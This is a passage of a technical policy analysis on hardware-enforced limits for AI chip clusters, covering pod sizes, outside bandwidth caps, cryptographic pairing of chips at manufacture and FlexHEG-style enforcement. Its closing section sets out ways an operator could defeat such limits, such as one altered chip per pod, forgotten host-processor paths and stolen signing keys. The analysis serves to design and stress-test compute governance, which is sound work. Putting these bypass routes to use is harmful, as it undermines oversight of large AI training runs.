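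In *FastAFD*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured more directly where a larger group stops helping. They served three models with 229 to 397 billion parameters on a rack of 72 GB200s, spreading the experts over 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 GPUs. Going beyond four GPUs raised decoding output per GPU by 22% to 114%. The best number of GPUs was 16 or 32 for every model and prompt length they tried.

Fu and colleagues also built a system that puts the experts on separate GPUs from the rest of the model. It did best on 48 GPUs, where it was 17% better than the ordinary arrangement. In one case, output per GPU was still rising when the system filled the whole rack, but at that size it was only 2% better than the ordinary arrangement. The experiments didn't include prefill, so they give a minimum number of chips for the decoding part of a pod.

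For open models on 2026 hardware, a pod of about 64 to 72 GPUs seems large enough, not counting spares, and 128 is more than most operators need. There is less evidence for the largest commercial models, because their developers rarely publish how they serve them. Such models would probably fit in a pod's memory, since even a model with 10 trillion parameters fits in one Vera Rubin rack.

### How a fixed number ages

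A small pod may become too small for new models after it leaves the factory. A group of eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, more than enough for Llama 3.1 405B at one byte per parameter but not for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which takes 800 GB even at half a byte per parameter. A pod of 128 H100s still has plenty of room for it. A buyer who expects to use the same chips for five years therefore has reason to ask for a larger pod than today's models need.

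The other problem arises when a rule keeps the same number of chips per pod for each new generation. The pod then gains training power faster than room for larger models. A Rubin GPU has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 but 8.8 times its 8-bit speed. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin trains 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell, while Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Enters Full Production* reports that it has only 1.5 times the GPU memory.

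The time a pod of 256 chips would need for DeepSeek-V3's main training run depends heavily on the chip. H800s would have taken about 14 months. GB200s would need about five months if they kept the lead over H100s that the Megatron Core measurements show. Rubin GPUs at the same utilization would take around six weeks.

To set the number for a new chip, a designer can turn the compute formula around:

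*n* = *C* / (*k* · *F* · *u* · *t*)

where *C* is now the size of the forbidden run and *k* is a safety margin, the factor by which a pod must fall short of it. With *C* at 10²⁵, a margin of 25 and a 90-day run, the formula gives about 130 H100s, close to Scher and Thiergart's number. For Rubin GPUs using 8-bit numbers it gives seven, which is probably too few to serve a large model efficiently. A pod of 56 Rubin GPUs would have a margin of only about three.

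No pod size on this hardware seems to allow efficient serving while keeping a single pod far below 10²⁵ operations. A higher threshold is easier to enforce. A frontier run on 100,000 H100s for 90 days performs about 3 × 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilization. To keep a pod to a hundredth of that, the designer could allow 57 Rubin GPUs, or half as many if developers can train with 4-bit numbers. That is roughly the number of chips in the largest DeepSeek-V4-Pro test. If the next generation of chips improves as much as the last, the limit would fall to 16, although serving the same model would also take fewer chips because each would be faster and have more memory.

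### Limiting chips or computing power

O'Gara and colleagues describe a rule that limits how many accelerators can be interconnected. This limit is easy to write down and for an inspector to check, but it counts very different products equally. A more complex rule could instead limit the pod's total computing power and let the number of chips follow from that.

A single limit on the number of chips in a pod would be too loose for some accelerators and too strict for others. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight types of accelerator and found that hosting one 70-billion-parameter model takes between 2 and 576 chips, depending on the type. One Cerebras CS-3, a processor made from an entire silicon wafer, has about 100 times the peak speed of a GPU, so a limit of 128 chips would allow a pod of wafers with the speed of nearly 13,000 GPUs. The same limit would exclude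 some harmless products, such as NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX rack for serving models, which has 256 processors but, according to Hashrate Index, only 128 GB of combined on-chip memory.

The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* describes a scheme in which chips would by default exchange data with others only at a very low rate. A user could request a small cluster, and the chips would confirm its membership with each other and check that their combined computing speed stayed below a limit. The report recommends setting this limit low enough that even many such clusters together could not feasibly carry out a training run above a given threshold, and setting it conservatively to allow for better algorithms. A manufacturer of fixed sets could instead apply the same limit at the factory, recalculating the pod size for each new product.

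A limit on a pod's total computing speed has to specify the numerical precision. A Vera Rubin rack is nearly nine times faster with 4-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers. If regulators set the limit at the speed of 128 H100s, a pod could have 31 Rubin GPUs if speed were measured at 16-bit precision, but only 14 at 8-bit precision. Regulators would do best to use whichever precision gives the highest useful training speed, and revise the choice when developers learn to train with fewer bits.

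A limit on computing power keeps the training ceiling steady, but it can make a pod worse at serving models. Fourteen Rubin GPUs have 4 TB of memory, compared with 10 TB for 128 H100s. That is still enough memory for several copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but 14 GPUs is far fewer than the 40 to 56 used in the Blackwell tests. If chip speed keeps growing faster than memory, each new generation of pods under a constant limit will have less memory than the last, while models get larger.

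There is also little point in holding new pods below the speed of clusters that anyone can already assemble from unrestricted chips, as the FlexHEG report observes. By that reasoning, a seller to a country with many unrestricted clusters of 1,000 H100s could allow about 110 Rubin GPUs per pod without exceeding those clusters' 8-bit speed.

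## Setting the data rate allowed outside the pod

After choosing the pod size, a designer must set the rate at which a pod may exchange data with everything outside it. The rate must be high enough for the pod to serve its users and low enough that several pods cannot usefully train one model together. Scher and Thiergart estimated both bounds for Llama 3.1 405B and arrived at a limit of 1 Mb/s in each direction, or 125 kilobytes per second (KB/s). They offer this number as an illustration of the method, and it changes considerably with newer chips and models.

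### What training and serving need

For most of its training run, Meta kept 128 copies of Llama 3.1 405B, each on 128 H100s, and one step took about 6.2 seconds. With ordinary data parallelism, each copy sends 810 GB of gradients and receives as much back at every step, so every group of 128 chips needs

810 GB / 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s

in each direction.

For serving, Scher and Thiergart start from Meta's report that 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 tokens of input per second. At the same speed per chip, a pod of 128 would read 40,000 tokens per second. With 17 bits per token and 8 bits per byte, the incoming traffic is

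40,000 × 17 / 8 = 85,000 bytes per second, or 85 KB/s

Outgoing traffic is lower because models generate text more slowly than they process it. Meta's 16 GPUs generated about 1,000 tokens per second, which scales to 17 KB/s for the pod. As a check, Scher and Thiergart also calculated the rate at which each group of 128 chips consumed text during training, which was 45 KB/s. They used the highest of these figures, 85 KB/s, as the data rate needed for serving, and training needs about 1.5 million times more.

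The gap is so large because each group processed only about 131,000 tokens per step before it had to send 810 GB. That is roughly 6 megabytes of gradient per token, while a token takes about 2 bytes. A developer can narrow the gap by letting each pod process more text between exchanges or by compressing the gradient.

### Allowing for better training methods

Scher and Thiergart assume that a violator could make exchanges both 100 times less frequent and 100 times smaller. They took these factors from experiments in low-communication training, mostly on much smaller models, and call the combination a rough estimate. Each pod would then send 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 megabytes per second (MB/s). They also assume that the chips keep computing while the data moves, so a pod with 13.1 MB/s of outside bandwidth would lose no time.

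They wanted to make training about 100 times slower, so they divided by another 100 and rounded down to 125 KB/s. The whole calculation is

*B* = *G* / (*T* · *h* · *c* · *S*)

where *B* is the limit, *G* the size of the gradient, *T* the time per step, *h* how many times rarer the exchanges become, *c* how many times smaller, and *S* the required slowdown.

These allowances use up almost the entire gap. The limit must be above 85 KB/s to allow serving and below 131 KB/s to cause a 100-fold slowdown. Lowering it below about 100 KB/s would add no further delay, because one pod working alone would take 128 times as long as Meta's 128 groups, and pods cooperating at that rate would be no faster.

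The result depends heavily on *h*. At 1 Mb/s, a compressed exchange of 8.1 GB takes 18 hours, long enough for a pod to complete more than 10,000 training steps by itself. A training method that still worked with 10,000 steps between exchanges would run at full speed despite the limit, so the limit works only if pods that train separately for that long gain little from combining their results.

### When one model spans several pods

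The calculation so far assumes that each pod holds a complete copy of the model. With pipeline parallelism, activations instead of gradients would cross the slow links. Scher and Thiergart checked this case with 128 pods training a model 128 times as deep as Llama. To favor the violator, they assumed that only 5,000 numbers represent each token between layers, compared with 16,384 in Llama. At 2 bytes per number, a token takes 10,000 bytes, so a 125 KB/s link carries 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the activations 100-fold would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second. They compare that rate with the 2.6 million tokens per second of Meta's training run, which implies that training would be about 2,000 times slower.

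That comparison makes the limit look stronger than it is. If each pod's share of the layers takes as much arithmetic as the whole of Llama, the same chips could process only about 21,000 tokens per second even with unlimited bandwidth, so 1,250 tokens per second is a 17-fold slowdown. A pod in the middle of the pipeline also has to receive corrections from the pod after it as well as activations from the pod before it. This halves the speed, making the slowdown about 34-fold, still well short of 100.

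However, assuming that activations can be compressed 100-fold is very generous. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from Lucid Computing, which is developing a similar limit, allows for fourfold compression and treats eightfold as speculative. With fourfold compression, the slowdown would be about 850-fold, so the 1 Mb/s limit would be low enough by a wide margin. The example run would also be impractical on 16,384 H100s with any network, since they would take about 15 years to process 10 trillion tokens.

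### A limit per chip or per pod

The 1 GB/s limit that BIS suggested in 2023 could be moderately strict if it applies to a whole pod, or almost meaningless if it applies to each chip. BIS's example caps traffic between a whole product and everything outside it, which most naturally means one limit for the pod. Ansari describes the version that CNAS discussed as a limit on communication between chips outside an authorized pod, which could also mean 1 GB/s for each chip.

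A limit of 1 GB/s per pod is about 130 times less than Llama's ordinary training needed, so it would meet the 100-fold target against a developer who used standard methods. But it is 76 times more than the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart estimate for low-communication training, so it would not slow that kind of training at all.

A limit of 1 GB/s per chip would give a pod of 128 chips a combined 128 GB/s, or 98% of what ordinary data-parallel training needed to exchange gradients. Even if the chips stopped computing during every exchange, a training step would take only about twice as long. The limit is one-fiftieth of an H100's normal network speed outside its fast local links, which SemiAnalysis gives as 50 GB/s. But 128 chips at that normal speed have a combined 6,400 GB/s, nearly 50 times what the gradient exchange requires.

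A specification should state the total data rate allowed for the pod, in each direction, over all links. This total is harder to enforce when the chips themselves apply the limit, because they share data at full speed and can pool their individual allowances. If each of 128 chips applied its own limit, that limit could be only about 8 kilobits per second for the pod to stay within 1 Mb/s. A single chip could instead handle all of the pod's outside traffic, but then the pod would depend on that chip.

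The total also has to include paths that the designer did not intend. O'Gara and colleagues point out that data can leave a chip through its connection to the server's CPU. With a limit as low as 1 Mb/s, even a slow hidden link would matter. A standard Ethernet cable carries at least 1,000 times that rate, and a radio link as fast as a 5G phone's carries about 500 times. For pods under inspection, Scher and Thiergart suggest a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

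### What a 2026 rack needs

Newer hardware serves text much faster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, made the same comparison for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Its gradient is 1.34 terabytes, so training with a step time of around 10 seconds would need about 134 GB/s in each direction. For serving, they assume up to 10,000 tokens per second per GPU in a pod of 72, at 2 bytes per token, which comes to 1.4 MB/s, about 12 times the 1 Mb/s limit. They stress that these figures are rough, but the ratio of training to serving bandwidth is now closer to 100,000 than to 1.5 million.

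Applying Scher and Thiergart's allowances to these numbers gives a limit of 134 KB/s, about a tenth of what the pod needs for serving. No single rate would allow full-speed serving and still slow training 100-fold. At the 1.4 MB/s needed for serving, low-communication training would be only about nine times slower.

Compressing the text could solve this. Scher and Thiergart expect that tokens can shrink to less than one bit each, and at one bit the rack would need only 90 KB/s. But someone would have to convert and compress all the text, including any encryption and addressing around it, before it crossed the boundary. Lucid Computing counts 4 bytes per token for ordinary text and triples that to cover the overhead. At 12 bytes per token, the same rack would need 8.6 MB/s without compression.

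Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a default threshold of 1 to 10 Mb/s, which an operator with unusual needs could negotiate. They also suggest a hard limit of 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s), based on tests with four GPUs. Lucid Computing recommends a much higher limit of 1 gigabit per second (125 MB/s) for a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. For a model with 6 trillion parameters that reads up to 450,000 tokens per second, it estimates that text would need 5 to 6 MB/s and requests full of images 30 to 60 MB/s. Its limit is at least double the highest estimate.

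Lucid Computing can accept such a high rate because it is trying to stop a different kind of training run, one for a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times larger than the model the pods serve. One copy of such a model, with everything else the chips must store to train it, would fill the GPU memory of at least 36 racks, so activations would have to cross the slow links constantly. Lucid Computing estimates that training would take at least 350 times as long.

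That estimate relies on a second restriction, which is that a router sends every incoming message to a random pod so that pods cannot choose their partners. If the operator could choose which pods shared a router, the slowdown might fall to a factor of 25. Lucid Computing says that an AI research tool generated the analysis, and nobody has yet built or attacked the system. For a model that can train within one pod, such as Llama 3.1 405B, 125 MB/s is nearly ten times what low-communication training would need.

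The table applies each limit to a pod of 128 H100s and the Llama 3.1 405B example. The last two columns show the bandwidth that training needs divided by the limit. A result of 1 or less means the limit would not slow training.

| Limit for the pod, in each direction | Time to load the model | Ordinary training need ÷ limit | Low-communication training need ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mb/s (Scher and Thiergart) | 75 days | 1 million | 105 |
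| 1 MB/s (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 9 days | 130,000 | 13 |
| 125 MB/s (Lucid Computing) | 1.8 hours | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 GB/s (BIS, per pod) | 14 minutes | 130 | 0.01 |
| 128 GB/s (BIS, if per chip) | 6 seconds | 1 | 0.0001 |

### What a low limit costs the user

Loading a model is the most obvious problem. At 1 Mb/s, Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to load, and a model with 10 trillion parameters at one byte each would take two and a half years. Disks inside the pod would let the chips reload a model after a restart, but every new or updated model would still have to cross the boundary once. Lucid Computing would also limit storage in each pod, since a violator could use it to hold part of a larger training run.

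Long documents are less of a problem, at least when sent as text. A million tokens take up about 2 megabytes, which a 1 Mb/s channel can deliver in 17 seconds if nobody else is using it. A 20-megabyte scan of the same document would take almost three minutes.

Images are harder to accommodate. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic between two servers, each with two A100s, while the system handled one request every two seconds. Summarizing text used about 10 KB/s on average. Generating images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels produced peaks of around 700 KB/s, more than five times the 1 Mb/s limit. Five-second video clips caused less traffic than images because each one took the chips much longer to compute. A full pod would presumably produce many more images than this small system. Scher and Thiergart suggest that most pods could handle only text, while a few under closer oversight could generate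 images and video.

Serving systems also move the intermediate results of prefill, known as the KV cache, between groups of chips. Cisco (2025) gives the cache's size as 131 KB per token for a model with 8 billion parameters. A 1 Mb/s channel could carry the cache for about one token per second, so moving the cache for a 10,000-token conversation would take nearly three hours. Sending the conversation's text instead would take a fifth of a second, and the receiving pod could then recompute the cache.

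Pods would therefore stop sharing caches, and an operator would want to send each conversation back to the pod that already held its cache. This conflicts with Lucid Computing's random router. In the test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with coding agents, the system reused about 95% of its earlier results. If random routing prevented all of that reuse, the chips would have to process up to 20 times as much input. Lucid Computing accounts for the extra traffic from resending conversations, but says the effect of random routing on serving performance needs more research.

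### Separate limits for each direction

Scher and Thiergart would ideally set separate limits for incoming and outgoing data, based on what a pod claims to be doing. This suits serving well because, in their example, answers need only a fifth as much bandwidth as questions, and loading a model requires almost no outgoing data. By contrast, the slower direction limits the speed of data-parallel training.

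A designer could allow 125 MB/s in and 125 KB/s out. Llama 3.1 405B would then load in under two hours, and users could send images and long files, but a compressed gradient would still take 18 hours to leave the pod. Reducing the outgoing limit to 17 KB/s, the estimated rate needed for text, would increase that to five and a half days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic, though its aim is to make its models harder to steal.

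This arrangement relies entirely on the outgoing limit. A violator could compress outgoing data much more heavily than incoming data, with some loss of accuracy in each pod's contribution. Fast incoming links would also let a central cluster send updated parameters to every pod several times a day, which could help with training methods where pods mostly generate text. Image generation would remain difficult because the images are outgoing data. Scher and Thiergart consider allowing models that accept many kinds of input but produce only text.

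### High-speed windows

The other proposed remedy is a physical switch that opens a fast connection for a short time, for instance once every 48 hours. The proposal doesn't specify how long the connection would stay open. At 400 Gb/s, or 50 GB/s, the pod could load Llama 3.1 405B in 16 seconds. In one minute it could take in 3 terabytes, nearly four copies of the model. If each of the 128 chips had its own 400 Gb/s link, the total for that minute would be 384 terabytes.

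Even a window just long enough to load one copy of the model would admit 37 times as much data as the normal channel carries in 48 hours, which is 21.6 GB at 1 Mb/s. If data could also leave during the window, the pods could exchange their full gradients without compression.

The time between windows probably matters more than their length. A pod could complete about 28,000 steps in 48 hours, far more than the few hundred between exchanges in the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite. With hourly windows, it would complete about 580. In one of those experiments, a small model trained with 500 steps between exchanges performed about as well as with ordinary training. Letting an operator update models every hour would therefore come close to allowing a working training network.

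A safer window would let data in but not out, and would close after a set number of bytes instead of a set time. For pods under inspection, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first loading the model onto a server that the inspectors trust. The server would check that the pod is allowed to receive the model before passing it on. This would prevent an operator from delivering the results of a joint training run as a routine update.

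They also consider counting total traffic over a longer period, and their prototype raises an alert at 2 GB per hour. The prototype measured traffic only every 15 seconds, so short bursts could fall between readings, but their data would still count toward the total. An hourly allowance suits image generation, which produces data in bursts, and gives little extra help to low-communication training, which depends mainly on the total amount of data. The allowance does not solve the loading problem, because loading Llama 3.1 405B at 2 GB per hour would still take 17 days.

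Exported chips may have no inspector to watch a switch or run a trusted server. A permanently faster incoming limit is probably simpler for them than a window, since the chip would not need a mechanism to determine when to open the connection.

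## Pairing the chips at manufacture and enforcing the pairing

Limits on pod size and outside bandwidth work only if each chip can tell members of its own pod from all other devices. No published work sets out the whole procedure for a fixed set. O'Gara and colleagues outline the main parts, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a protocol for forming an encrypted cluster from secure chips of a related design. These accounts, together with the way manufacturers already make secure chips, suggest six steps.

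All six rely on public-key cryptography. Each chip has a private key, which never leaves it, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The chip signs messages with its private key. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature is genuine, or encrypt a message that only that chip can read.

### From a new chip to a working pod

The chip designer builds a root of trust into the chip, and the foundry manufactures it with the rest of the chip. When the chip first receives power, the root of trust generates a random key pair. O'Gara and colleagues consider this safer than having a factory machine generate the key, copy it into the chip and delete the original, because nobody has to trust that the factory kept no copy. The designer enters the public key in a registry of genuine chips. According to Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, up to ten parties may then handle the chip during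 packaging and testing. Anyone who relies on the pairing must trust that the design has no hidden flaw, that the foundry followed it, and that the registry lists only real chips.

A server assembler then connects the chips and tests them as a group. The test should come before the group's membership becomes permanent, because a faulty chip would otherwise leave the pod one working chip short. If 1% of chips fail at this stage, a group of 72 has about a 48% chance of containing no faulty chips (0.99⁷²). The chips need their fast links for the test, so the manufacturer would have to issue a temporary permission and make sure it expires.

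To record the members, the assembler's equipment sends each chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. The signature proves that the chip holds the private key matching its registry entry. The public keys become the pod's membership list. Whoever approves the list must check that it is within the permitted pod size and that no chip belongs to another pod, since a chip on two lists could pass data between the two pods at full speed. The list must also match the hardware in the rack, which an inspector could confirm for a sample of finished pods.

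An authority then makes the list binding in one of two ways. It can sign the list, if each chip holds the authority's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. O'Gara and colleagues describe this arrangement for chip licenses, and it would work equally well for membership lists. Alternatively, the manufacturer can write the list into one-time memory, which is made of tiny fuses that nobody can reset. A list of 72 members takes about 2.3 kilobytes if each entry is a 32-byte fingerprint of a public key. The one-time memory could instead hold a single fingerprint of the whole list, with the list itself in ordinary memory, because any change to the list would change the fingerprint.

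For exported chips, the authority would probably be the manufacturer. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, regulators set the limits and manufacturers produce hardware that enforces them. Under a treaty, several governments could share the role. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues' FlexHEG interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), proposes that chips accept new firmware only if a minimum number of authorized parties have signed it, and the same rule could apply to pod lists. Whoever controls the signing key can create a pod of any size, so the key is the most sensitive secret in the scheme.

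Each time the owner starts the pod, the root of trust in every chip checks that the firmware carries the designer's signature, a process called secure boot. It then checks the membership list, and each chip uses new random numbers to verify the identities of all the other chips in the pod. The manufacturer and the government are not involved in this step, but its security depends on the firmware having no exploitable errors and the private keys remaining secret.

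Finally, the chips open their fast links. Public-key cryptography is too slow for large amounts of data, so each chip generates a random session key for a faster cipher, encrypts a copy for each member and sends out the copies. Petrie and Aarne use one session key per sender, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. A pod of 72 then needs 72 keys instead of one for each of its 2,556 pairs. But a single compromised member could read the other members' traffic or forge messages in their names. Anything a chip sends outside the pod must pass through a limiter, which counts the bytes and holds back any excess.

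### A pod of four chips

Suppose a manufacturer has paired chips A, B, C and D, and each stores the same signed list of four public keys. When the owner switches on the power, each chip's root of trust verifies its firmware and the signature on the list. Chip A then sends chip B a random number. B signs the number together with its firmware version and a fingerprint of its list, and returns the result, a simple form of attestation. A checks the signature against the key listed for B and confirms that both chips have the same list. Every chip does this with the other three, making 12 checks in total. Each chip then sends each of the others an encrypted copy of its session key. Once all four chips hold the same four session keys, the fast links open.

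Now the owner connects chip E, a genuine chip of the same model from another pod. E's signature and firmware are valid, but its public key is not on the list, so the other chips do not send it session keys. E cannot read their traffic, and their fast links reject its messages, which lack a valid authentication code. E's own list does not include A, B, C or D, so its fast links stay closed too. The five chips can still exchange data at the slow outside rate. E cannot pass as B because it would have to sign a new random number with B's private key, which it does not have.

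The designer must also decide what the chips do after rejecting an unknown one. If they disabled themselves, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, a technician who plugged in the wrong cable could put an expensive rack out of action. It is probably better to record the attempt and permanently disable the chips only if the firmware has been altered or the enclosure broken. A missing chip is less of a concern because the list only sets a maximum. If D fails, A, B and C can keep working together.

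### When in production to pair the chips

The chips in a large pod come from more than one silicon wafer. A standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for at most 86 dies (individual pieces of silicon) of 820 square millimeters, the size that Petrie and colleagues use for a GPU, and the manufacturer discards some of those as incomplete or faulty. Each Rubin GPU joins two dies of roughly that size, so a rack of 72 GPUs needs at least 144. The dies go through testing and packaging separately before being installed in the same rack.

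Pairing at the packaging stage would involve the fewest companies, but only the parts of a single accelerator are together at that point. The packaging company can bind those parts to each other, so that a processor and its memory stop working if someone combines either with other parts. To pair a whole pod at this stage, the manufacturer would have to assign chips to each other on paper and keep them together through every later stage, and a single failure would break up the set.

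Pairing chips during board assembly suits small pods. A common server board holds eight GPUs, which the assembler can connect, test and pair in one place. An NVL72 rack has four GPUs per tray, so pairing at this stage would produce pods of only four.

For a pod of 72, the natural time to pair the chips is during rack assembly, when all the members are present along with their switches and CPUs. However, many people handle the unpaired chips before then. Petrie and colleagues' design would reduce the risk from theft, since its chips communicate slowly with everything until they form an approved cluster. A thief who took chips before pairing could use each one alone but could not join them into a cluster. The rack assembler, which may be a contractor in another country, should not hold the signing key, but it could send each list of chips to be paired to the manufacturer to check and sign.

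A pod of 128 or 256 GPUs would span several of these racks, so the manufacturer might have to complete the pairing in the customer's data center. The customer, who is the most likely violator, would then have access to the equipment during the most sensitive step.

### Wiring, lists and encrypted links

A designer could bind the members of a pod by wiring alone. The fast links would run only between members, and the pod's one other connection would be slow. This needs no secret keys, and an inspector can check it by looking. The physical switch that Scher and Thiergart propose has the same advantage. But an owner can move the cables, so a wired pod needs regular inspections or an enclosure that shows when someone has opened it.

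Each chip can store a list of permitted identities and check its peers against it at start-up, which allows ordinary cables and switches to stay in place. This method reduces performance very little, because data then moves without encryption. However, the check only establishes which devices were connected at start-up, and later messages carry no proof of origin. O'Gara and colleagues mention occasional random identity checks during operation as a fallback, but expect them to be less secure than encryption.

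Encrypted links extend the check to every message. The cipher that Petrie and Aarne propose, AES-GCM, scrambles the data and adds a code that exposes any forgery. They estimate that it takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100's NVLink ports can move 900 billion bytes per second, so encrypting all of that traffic takes

900 × 10⁹ × 75 ≈ 6.8 × 10¹³ operations per second

or about 3% of the chip's 8-bit computing speed. For a Rubin GPU, with 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the same calculation gives 1.3% at NVIDIA's current NVLink figure of 3 TB/s, or 1.5% at the older figure of 3.6 TB/s. Dedicated circuits can do this work, so the cost is mainly chip area and power. The added delay can also be small, because the circuits can prepare the scrambling pattern before the data arrives.

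Encryption controls which devices can read a message but does not stop a member of the pod from decrypting it and passing it on. The pod therefore needs the outside limiter whichever method the designer chooses. Petrie and colleagues would make an exception for data that only the same cluster can decrypt, letting it leave at full speed so that an owner could make fast backups that are useless to other pods.

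Encrypted links seem necessary for exported chips that nobody will inspect. Where inspectors visit regularly, fixed wiring in a sealed rack might be enough without encryption.

### Switches and the host processor

In an NVL72 rack, data travels between GPUs through NVLink switches. A switch that only forwards encrypted data needs no keys. Some switches also do arithmetic, such as adding up gradients, which requires decrypting the data. Petrie and Aarne would give such switches their own keys and treat them as full participants. In a fixed set, these switches would need a place on the membership list and the same protection as the accelerators. Otherwise, a switch that holds the pod's keys and has a spare port could pass data to another pod.

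The host processor is the CPU that assigns work to the GPUs and supplies their data. In many servers, it connects to them over PCIe. If a designer limited only NVLink, data could still travel from the GPU to the CPU and out through the server's network card. O'Gara and colleagues expect this route to be slower than a direct link. But Petrie and Aarne put the PCIe bandwidth of an H100 at 128 GB/s, about a million times the 1 Mb/s in Scher and Thiergart's example.

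The designer could limit the PCIe connection, but then the GPUs could not make much use of CPU memory or quickly load a model from disks inside the pod. It would probably be better to make the CPUs and network cards members of the pod too, and apply the limit where data leaves the pod. For their own system, Petrie and Aarne see the network card as a promising place for controls, because other companies can make replacement cards and recent models already have programmable processors and encryption circuits. However, data could bypass the card through other ports, so the manufacturer would have to close or cover all of them.

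None of these components has complete information about the pod. O'Gara and colleagues note that a CPU may have no information about the wider network, and that network cards and switches detect only the devices directly connected to them. The signed membership list would give them all the same description of the pod.

### What 2026 products already include

Chipmakers have already built much of the necessary hardware for confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. Companies that rent computers use it to keep their data secret from the cloud provider. According to Ansari, the H100 has secure boot, attestation and keys that the manufacturer fused into the chip. It also has circuits that encrypt PCIe traffic. O'Gara and colleagues expected later chips to need similar circuits for NVLink before confidential computing could cover several GPUs.

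The Vera Rubin generation has that capability. NVIDIA says its confidential computing extends across the full NVL72 rack, and VentureBeat describes encryption on every connection among its GPUs and CPUs. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that software for the platform can encrypt network traffic at up to 800 Gb/s. Ansari's comment in April 2026 that confidential computing does not yet support multi-GPU workloads is therefore out of date. Attestation of a whole rack may be less mature. The program of the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, lists an NVIDIA talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system.

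A Vera Rubin rack thus has most of the hardware for an encrypted pod of 72 GPUs. But confidential computing lets the operator choose which chips work together and keeps other parties out, whereas a fixed set has to restrict the operator.

| Part of a fixed set | In 2026 products? | What a fixed set would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key in each chip | Yes | Stronger protection against an owner with physical access |
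| Secure boot | Yes | Firmware that enforces the pairing |
| Attestation | Yes | Proof to an outsider that the pod has no extra members |
| Link encryption | Yes, across a full rack | Keys available only to a fixed group |
| Binding membership list | No known example | A signed or permanent list in every member |
| Outside limit that the owner cannot remove | No known example | A limiter that covers every path out of the pod |
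| Enclosure that reacts to tampering | Only on smaller security devices | Cooling and fast connections for AI chips |

CNAS warns that commercial security features generally do not protect against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. They may still stop a company that only wants to avoid a rule. Ansari expects such companies to rely mostly on changes to firmware and software, which secure boot can in principle prevent.

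### FlexHEG as an enforcement platform

A manufacturer could enforce the pairing with the accelerator's own security processor or with a separate component. FlexHEG uses a separate component, a small "guarantee processor" next to the accelerator inside a secure enclosure. In the strongest version of FlexHEG, all data enters and leaves the accelerator through this component, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock. The interlock could enforce a pod boundary without relying on the accelerator's firmware, and manufacturers could adapt it to different brands of accelerator.

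In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, the guarantee processor can get other chips' public keys either from an outside authority, which may approve or refuse each connection, or from a table on the device. A fixed set could use a table that contains only the keys of the pod's members.

Petrie and colleagues see a limit on cluster size as a minimal rule that would exempt small clusters from more intrusive checks. They also suggest always letting owners return to a permanently approved firmware version that enforces only this limit. A fixed set might therefore be a practical first use of FlexHEG.

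But FlexHEG is much more complicated than a fixed set requires. Its guarantee processor would need about 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power to check some calculations independently, while a fixed set only has to verify signatures, manage keys and count bytes. FlexHEG also needs a way to update its rules, which gives attackers another target. A manufacturer that only wants to sell locked pods would probably do better with a simpler design. Governments that distrust each other's suppliers might prefer FlexHEG, because its designers want to publish the plans so that all sides can compare them with scans of randomly selected chips.

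### How the restriction could fail

A compromised root of trust could let another device use a chip's identity, or let the chip run firmware that ignores the restriction. A key stolen from one chip mainly threatens one pod, but a design error or a leak of the manufacturer's signing key could threaten every pod. When the attacker is a government, Ansari considers a backdoor in the supply chain more serious than attacks on individual chips, because it could affect an entire production run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking a scanned chip against its published design as an open research problem.

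Even if the pairing works as designed, data can also leave by a path the designer forgot to cover, such as the connection through the host processor. Stronger cryptography would not fix this, because the error is in the specification. Testers can look for such errors by listing every port in the pod and measuring all the traffic that leaves it.

O'Gara and colleagues observe that a fixed set could be much cheaper to defeat than a restriction that has to be removed from every chip, because an attacker could bridge pods with a few altered devices. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips in pods of 128, and altering one chip costs $100,000 (an invented figure). If each chip needed its own license to run, the operator would have to alter all 100,000, at a cost of $10 billion. If one altered chip per pod is enough to defeat a fixed set, the operator has to alter only 782, which divides the cost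 by roughly the pod size, to $78 million.

One device per pod could be enough because it can collect the averaged gradients from the other members and pass them on. An H100's usual 50 GB/s network port can carry 38% of the traffic each pod needed for ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B, and thousands of times the traffic Scher and Thiergart estimate for low-communication training. The other 127 chips would detect nothing unusual, since pod members normally send each other gradients.

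This weakens one of the main arguments for hardware restrictions. Ansari argues that even a government could not economically alter thousands of chips one by one. That may be true where every chip must be altered, but the operator in this example needs to alter fewer than a thousand. Larger pods reduce the number further, to 391 with 256 chips per pod.

### Tamper protection, self-tests and inspection

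Because an attacker may need to alter only one device per pod, the cost of altering a single device matters a great deal. The strongest defense is a tamper-respondent enclosure, which detects a break-in and responds by erasing keys or permanently disabling the chip. A conductive mesh in the walls can detect the break-in, with a battery to keep it working when the power is off. The chip can also calculate its secret key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure, so that damaging the enclosure destroys the key. This method needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne note that generating the key may take several seconds, which is too slow to respond to some attacks without additional sensors.

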